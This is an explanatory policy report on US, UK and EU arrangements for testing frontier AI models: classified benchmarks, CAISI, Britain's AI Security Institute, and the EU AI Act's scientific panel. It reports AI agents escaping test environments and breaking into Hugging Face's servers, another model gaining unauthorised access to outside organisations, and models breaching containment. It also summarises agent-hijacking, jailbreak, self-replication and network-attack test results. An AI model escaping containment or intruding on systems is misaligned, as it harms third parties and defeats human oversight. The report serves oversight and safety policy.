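- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model

The messages about trusted partners run from June 25 to September 17, so the government began clearing partners five weeks before the framework was final and was still doing so afterwards. The first message came a day before Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so the arrangement may have grown partly out of that dispute. The list doesn't name the companies involved.

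The office said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests that developers propose their own customers as partners and officials then approve them. An organisation that is not already a customer of a leading developer might therefore struggle to get early access, however much it needs the protection.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. The government identified only one, the May draft of the order, and withheld it, citing attorney-client privilege among other grounds.

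For the framework itself, the government relied partly on the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's August comment. The government may have classified the text later, or the text may contain details of the classified benchmark. As of early November, there was no sign of a court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

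Protect Democracy argues that the secrecy also makes safety research harder. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed reports on the incident within about six weeks. Researchers trying to prevent a repeat can't find out whether the government tests for this kind of failure. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the order calls for a benchmark of what models can do in cyber, and a model's skill at hacking doesn't show whether it will hack someone without being told to.

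### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The main objection to the order is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu makes this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), adding that nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. For example, if a benchmark consisted mostly of tasks that are unusually hard for models, the NSA would classify too few models as covered, and the officials who chose the tasks would also review the results.

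The order calls for a threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could mean choosing the threshold, judging each model, or both. Liu reads it as both, which is probably right in practice because the order doesn't name anyone else to judge the models.

The order provides for some outside opinion. The director has to consult several other officials, though they all work for the same President. The government can also share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer that sees only its own result can't check whether the NSA treated its competitors the same way.

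The government defends the secrecy by saying that disclosing the withheld records could gravely damage national security. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If the tasks were public, they could end up in a model's training data and make its score meaningless. A public threshold would also reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA. But neither reason requires the same agency to write and mark the test. Outside assessors with security clearances could check the NSA's work without publishing it, which is roughly what Liu proposes. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would be much less sensitive.

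The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does for a federal standard. The firm also expects the voluntary scheme to become harder to refuse as more companies join. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

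### CAISSI's mandate and agreements

CAISI is, at least officially, the more open of the two testers. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It evaluates American models and examines foreign ones for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. It works with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and OSTP on evaluation methods.

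CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." This is an awkward task for a testing institute, because if CAISI reports that an American model is dangerous, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which later signed the White House accord,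 was not among these five developers.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Testing can involve models with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

The agreements don't cover every frontier developer or provide for the public to see the results, two limits that the Congressional Research Service noted in the 2024 versions.

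### What CAISSI found about GLM-5.2

CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of its published work. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISSI tested the model after its release, which meant it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation, and published its findings on July 17.

As part of the assessment, NIST (2026) compared GLM-5.2's general abilities with those of other models and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but behind the American frontier. Its overall level was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

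CAISSI combines results from many tasks into a single scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, as NIST (2026) explains. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 and solves the task about 91% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves once in 100 tries, the same 400 points raise the success rate only to about 9%. The scale is useful for ranking models and tracking progress over time. But a score doesn't show whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, and a government couldn't use it as a safety threshold without further tests.

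CAISI also tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. The results suggested that GLM-5.2 might be more resistant to both than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

The jailbreak result is of limited use because CAISI tried only prompt-based jailbreaks. It also pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the model's safeguards anyway. Resistance to hijacking is more useful because it protects users who want the model to behave properly.

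The assessment also covers Z.ai's business, including its 2025 revenue of $105 million and the rise in its market value from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July. These figures have no bearing on safety, but CAISI's mandate includes tracking international competition in AI.

### Budget, directors and the halt in publication

CAISSI has only $10 million a year for this range of work, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The frontier developers whose models it tests are mostly American, so if anything it has more to do than the British institute.

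It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement was apparently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described as newly appointed in early May. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Some staff have left too, and officials have asked those who remain to report informally to a White House office.

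In August, within weeks of the GLM-5.2 assessment, Congress began asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November, the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and the risk report it had asked PCAST to write.

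The halt matters more because the NSA's benchmark is classified. CAISI may well have continued testing under its agreements, and the government and the developers may be learning a great deal from the results. But other scientists can't check the methods, and a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a new model has to rely mostly on what its developer publishes and on tests by private groups and foreign institutes.

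## How does Britain divide the work between its chief scientific adviser and the AI Security Institute?

Britain's chief scientific adviser advises ministers on every kind of science and brings in outside experts, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. In practice, AISI also gives the government much of its advice on frontier AI. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that AI might outrun human control, he read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. Neither the adviser nor AISI can make a developer hand over a model, and a committee of MPs has called this a critical gap.

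### The chief scientific adviser's network

Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist, became the government's chief scientific adviser in April 2023. Most ministries have their own chief scientific adviser too, and McLean leads the network that connects them. This arrangement suits AI because it affects every ministry. The health adviser can judge what a faulty model would do in a hospital, and the defence adviser knows more about weapons. But the network doesn't test frontier models, so its members rely on AISI, the developers or published research for test results.

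The chief adviser normally chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government is now planning for emergencies caused by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2026 that officials were working on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. He did not mention the Government Office for Science (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a serious incident, ministers would probably need both AISI, which could work out what the model had done, and SAGE, which would be better placed to find the doctors or electrical engineers who understood the damage.

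### Two reports from 2023

The office's best-known work on AI is a review of digital regulation, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, which McLean's predecessor, Patrick Vallance, published in March 2023 at the request of the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt. Vallance looked for ways that regulation could help new technologies reach the market. He recommended that within six months regulators jointly open an AI "sandbox" where companies could try out products under supervision. He also asked the government to settle whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work.

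The government accepted the recommendations, but the results were modest. In April 2024, four regulators opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot in which companies could ask for informal advice, rather than a full sandbox. On copyright, officials brought AI companies and rights holders together to write a voluntary code, but the government announced in February 2024 that they had failed to agree. The review was never meant to produce a safety test for frontier models, and it did not lead to one.

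The second report, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, came out in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. The Government Office for Science described five ways that AI might develop by 2030:

- Highly capable but unpredictable AI systems spread widely, and some cause serious harm.
- AI automates many jobs, and the public turns against it.
- Many moderately capable systems are in use, and criminals exploit them.
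- A very capable system seems safe and becomes part of daily life, but nobody is sure that people can control it.
- AI disappoints, and progress is slower than expected.

These were scenarios for planning, not forecasts, and the office did not say which was the most likely. It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to humanity's existence from future frontier AI. The report served as background for the summit, but it did little to bring about AISI, because the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was already at work.

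The fourth scenario describes a problem that AISI still has. Even when a model passes every test, its testers may still be unsure whether they could control it or a more capable successor.

The two sides have shared people from early on. Alex van Someren, then the chief scientific adviser for national security, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Vallance became science minister in 2024 and now chairs the AI Taskforce. Despite the similar name, the AI Taskforce is a new body that oversees AI policy and reports to the prime minister.

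### Offices and office-holders in late 2026

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 and rearranged the departments. Science policy now belongs to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan is a minister both there and in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work (Narayan, 2026, heading of *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

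| Post or body | Who holds or leads it | Role on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government chief scientific adviser | Angela McLean | Advises on all science, leads the departmental advisers |
| Prime minister's adviser on AI | Jade Leung until the end of September 2026; the government promised a successor | Personal advice to the prime minister |
| Minister for AI | Kanishka Narayan | Policy, and reporting to Parliament |
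| AI Taskforce | Patrick Vallance | Oversees the government's wider AI programme |
| AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Tests models, researches safety, advises ministers |

AISI's website still describes it as part of DSIT, the department that founded it. But the Cabinet Office announced the institute's latest senior appointment and issued the statement informing Parliament about its access to new models. Whichever department it formally belongs to, the institute's work has evidently moved closer to the prime minister.

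Advice and testing have been closely connected. Until September 2026, for example, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

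Combining the two jobs meant the prime minister heard about test results from someone who had helped build the tests. But such an adviser is less likely to point out what the tests miss. A chief scientific adviser who doesn't run AISI could do that more easily.

### How AISI gets models and tests them

Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, often shortly before release, and AISI can ask for a version with weaker safeguards. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

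AISI's methods include:

- automated sets of questions and tasks, which are cheap to repeat on each new model
- "red-teaming", in which experts try to break a model's safeguards
- agent tests, in which a model has tools and works through a long task by itself
- uplift studies of how much a model helps novices

The AI Security Institute runs many of its automated tests on Inspect, its own software, which it gives away so that other testers can run and check similar evaluations.

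The government has narrowed its public description of the institute over time. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in 2023 the government took AI safety to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI assisting with chemical and biological weapons, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI has nevertheless continued to study loss of control over AI, which could happen without the involvement of a criminal or hostile state.

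AISI gives its detailed findings to the developer and the government, and publishes part of its work. It also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The public therefore sees general trends and some individual results, but can't assume AISI has published everything it found about a given model.

### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is AISI's broadest public account of its results and draws on two years of testing. Its figures are a year old, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to the latest models.

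- **Hacking:** Models completed about half of the cyber tasks set at the level of an apprentice, up from about a tenth in early 2024.
- **Self-replication:** On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.
- **Safeguards:** AISI's red team took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later.

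The third result is encouraging, but the red team eventually broke the newer model. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that every system AISI tested could be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies. Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker but might not stop a well-funded group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it in seconds.

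AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 went further than the apprentice tasks. Anthropic's model had to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network, and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. So the result is good evidence that the model could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a bank with a security team on duty. If AISI had allowed only one attempt, it would most likely have recorded a failure.

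Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on the gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Gaps at this stage matter because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, so a test in the week before release would have come too late.

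"The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," the minister Kanishka Narayan said in September (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The government has started using AI to strengthen its own systems. In two pilot programmes across 18 departments, it found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in government software, according to Narayan's October statement.

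### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's most influential recent publication was a four-page letter rather than a test report. On November 29, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), used *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* to brief Burnham on the growing risks, and he had it published the next day.

Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The first says that companies are using AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". In the second, the directors say they believe, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The committee's chair for business published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*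 (Byrne, 2026).

The directors also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is the kind of advice traditionally expected from a chief scientific adviser. It gives a judgement, states how uncertain it is, and leaves the decision to the prime minister. McLean may have advised Burnham privately too, since the prime minister mentioned taking "considerable advice" before speaking. But the body Burnham quoted was AISI, probably because it works with the models directly.

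### Washington's request to developers

AISI's access to new models depends on the US government as well as the companies. On October 11, 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now reversed this decision. A Reuters summary of the story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), gave no reason for the original request. The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

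Narayan's statement to Parliament the next day is consistent with the report, although the minister didn't mention a request. Over the previous few weeks, the British government had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

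The request had no legal force, but American developers had good reason to take it seriously. In June, the administration had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including British testers, from two Anthropic models. If the administration did so again, AISI could lose access to a model even if its developer wanted the test to go ahead.

In return, Britain can offer the help of AISI, which has more money than its American counterpart and can find weaknesses that a developer would rather fix before release. That gives Washington a reason to allow the sharing but doesn't oblige it to.

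### Private testers

AISI concentrates on a small number of frontier models, so a hospital or bank that buys an ordinary AI product needs someone else to check it. The government hopes private companies will do this. These companies sell "assurance", meaning evidence that an AI system works as intended and complies with the law.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. But companies that independently check other firms' systems make up a fairly small part of the market.

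Customers can't easily tell good assurers from bad ones, and assurers can't do much without information from developers. The department decided to start with the assurers. It planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills assurers need. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, but did not make assurance compulsory.

The roadmap would do little for frontier models at first. Like AISI, private assurers need the developer's permission, and they have less influence with developers than a government does. They also usually get their income from the companies they check.

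### "Guardrails for growth"

Pressure for a law grew after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

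The other committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, held a hearing on October 13. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Current staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then gave evidence, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

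Five weeks later, on November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report from the inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but finds that it depends on voluntary cooperation and on AISI's ability to attract talented staff. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. Three of the gaps directly concern testing.

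**Access to models.** Britain has no statutory power to access a model. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. A developer could stop cooperating when it had something to hide or, as the October dispute showed, when another government asked it to.

Nobody has to independently check a company's claims about the safety of its models. Companies don't have to act on AISI's assessments when they disagree with them, so even if AISI had access to a model and found a serious problem, the developer could still release it.

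Developers don't have to show that a model is safe before they release it. At present, the burden is on testers to find a problem in the time they have. Requiring evidence of safety before release would shift that burden to the developer, who knows the model best and controls the timetable. Someone independent would still have to judge the evidence, so this proposal depends on the previous one.

The other gaps include no power to halt a model's deployment, weak controls on how companies use models internally, and no compulsory incident reporting. The committee also wants the government to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, which would give AISI a threshold to test against that it currently lacks. It argues that ministers who answer to Parliament must make these decisions, informed by researchers.

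The committee also suggests that Britain may need a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British health and safety law already puts a similar duty on employers. A general duty would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests, but developers would be less certain about what they had to do.

The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer might then release its model later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all, and people abroad could still use an untested model to attack British hospitals. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

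### Whether AISI should become a regulator

If Parliament creates these powers, it must also decide who should hold them. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues for giving AISI a statutory basis and regulatory powers. It notes that Kyle had earlier promised to turn the voluntary codes into law and make frontier companies release their safety data.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* agrees that frontier AI needs a narrow law and that AISI should be independent of ministers. But it opposes making AISI a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may well share less with a tester that can fine them, but the events in October showed that trust alone doesn't secure access.

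Britain could separate the two jobs by giving a regulator the power to demand a model and halt its release, while AISI ran the tests and reported the results. It would then need to decide which regulator should have that power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

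### The government's response so far

By convention, the government has two months to reply to a Commons committee, so its formal response to "Guardrails for growth" is due in mid-January 2027. Burnham, the prime minister, gave an early indication of his views on November 30, when he proposed to the Liaison Committee four principles for an international agreement. Britain hopes to reach that agreement as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Byrne, who was questioning him, said the principles echoed much of "Guardrails for growth".

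| Gap identified by the committee | What Burnham announced |
|---|---|
| No power to obtain models | Asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with evaluations |
| No independent verification | Independent experts should be able to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories |
| No safety evidence required before release | Developers should be open about what they know of the risks |
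| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers should report incidents quickly |

Burnham agreed with the committee most clearly on verification. Experts placed inside the laboratories could also help with harms that occur before release, because they would see models during training. Their value would depend on whether they could publish their findings. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

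The principles are aims for an international agreement, and the announcement did not include a British law to enforce them. The government plans to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering whether to strengthen the bill to cover AI incidents and loss of control. But requiring a hospital or power company to report an attack would not give AISI access to the AI model used in it.

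AISI's role is set to grow. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain will offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million, but AISI will get only part of it because the money also has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

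## What powers do scientific experts have under the EU's AI Act?

The one formal power the AI Act gives outside scientists is to warn the European Commission that a model is dangerous. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The scientists can't inspect or restrict a model on their own authority, but the Commission can. It already has several of the powers that British MPs asked for in November 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself and, in extreme cases, have it taken off the European market.

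By early December 2026, there was no public report of a formal alert from the scientific panel. But its members had helped draft the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The areas include model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of training compute. Most members are academics.

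At least four-fifths of the 60 experts must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and none of those countries may have more than three. The rule spreads the seats across many countries, but few people specialise in evaluating frontier models. Five of the experts, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge.

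The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. An earlier draft ruled out any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). That stricter rule would probably have excluded many of the people who know frontier models best.

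Members must disclose many interests that would not disqualify them. The form covers the past five years of jobs, consulting and unpaid posts, as well as research funding for the member or the member's institution. Members must also declare current investments and the relevant interests of close family. A scientist who left OpenAI last year could therefore join, but the public would be able to see that they had worked there.

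The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission picks the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also helps run the panel's secretariat.

### How an alert could lead to a test

Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert if some members have a well-founded suspicion, for example, that a new model can guide novices through attacks on hospital networks in several countries. The panel may also send one if a model seems to qualify as having "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

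The hospital case would then go through these steps:

1. The members gather evidence. They can start without being asked, and can hold hearings with outsiders. If they need a developer's documents, a third of the panel has to back the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 if every seat is filled.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks don't start until it has a complete alert.
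4. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on what to do.
5. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act or evaluate the model under Article 92. For an evaluation it can require access to the model, including its source code, and it can hire panel members or other independent experts to run the tests.
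6. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it under Article 93. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The procedure has some weak points. Only the three panel members assigned to a task may see documents that the Commission obtains for it, so most of those voting on an alert would have to trust their colleagues' reading of the evidence. The Commission pays members for work that the AI Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The AI Office must explain why it refuses to obtain documents for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closes an alert without acting.

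The Commission doesn't need an alert to use any of these powers. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text only permits the Commission to follow up. The main effect of an alert is that the AI Office has to make a decision quickly.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four extra duties:

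- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model against theft and tampering

These duties have applied since August 2025, but they don't specify any tests. A Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties contributed.

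The Code's safety chapter requires a developer to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer has to test the model about as hard as a realistic attacker would. In the earlier example of 40 practice networks, a developer would struggle to justify giving the model only one try per task if a criminal could easily make ten.

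The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks and the test results. If the risks are not acceptable, it must reduce them before releasing the model or hold the model back. After a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

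That covers most parts of a testing standard. The important exception is the threshold. Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, although it has to justify its choice to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore get the same score on the same cyber test, and one could release its model while the other held back.

The European Commission is still working out what parts of the Code mean in practice. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who monitor it, those who oversee its management and those who provide assurance. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the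 qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that they do.

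### The first enforcement cases

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It used this power the same month to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of recalling models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

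Two incidents prompted the warning. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

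On October 9, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, and it later contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

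So far, the panel has had its influence through ordinary advice. The Commission's account of the November 23 meeting doesn't mention an alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, since the secretariat's publication rules don't mention alerts and let it withhold business secrets. But there was little need for an alert in these cases, because the AI Office was already investigating.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this leaves the Commission without authority over test environments. But the Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models involved was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to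 claim the exemption.

If the lawyers are right, the panel could correctly identify a dangerous model during internal testing, but the Commission might still have to wait until the model is released before acting.

Even where the law is clear, the AI Office has few people to enforce it. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect, far fewer than Britain's AISI has for its voluntary testing. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. A formal right to inspect a model doesn't help much unless the Commission has people who can test it properly.

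### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Most of these systems are far less capable than frontier models, but the Act classifies them as high-risk because of what people use them for.

A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Writing a test from the word "appropriate" alone would be hard. A harmonised standard is meant to turn that requirement into something a company can check, for example by specifying how to measure a hiring tool's error rate for different groups of applicants.

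Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and civil society to a joint committee on AI. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is listed, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" for the requirements it covers. If the maker of a hiring tool tests it as the standard specifies, authorities have to assume that the tool meets those requirements unless they can show otherwise. A company may use a different method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so the people who write it have a lot of influence over what the law requires.

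Outside experts also advise on this work through the Advisory Forum, but the Forum can't issue qualified alerts. The Commission set it up at the same time as the scientific panel. It has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), and the standards organisations have permanent seats.

The standards were due in April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

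The delay had several causes. The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the drafters were working from a text that kept changing. Existing international standards were mostly about how a company manages AI, while the Act requires a product to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It is much harder to agree on how much discrimination a hiring tool may show than on how strong a bolt must be. The committees also work by consensus, which slows the work because many participants can object.

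### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

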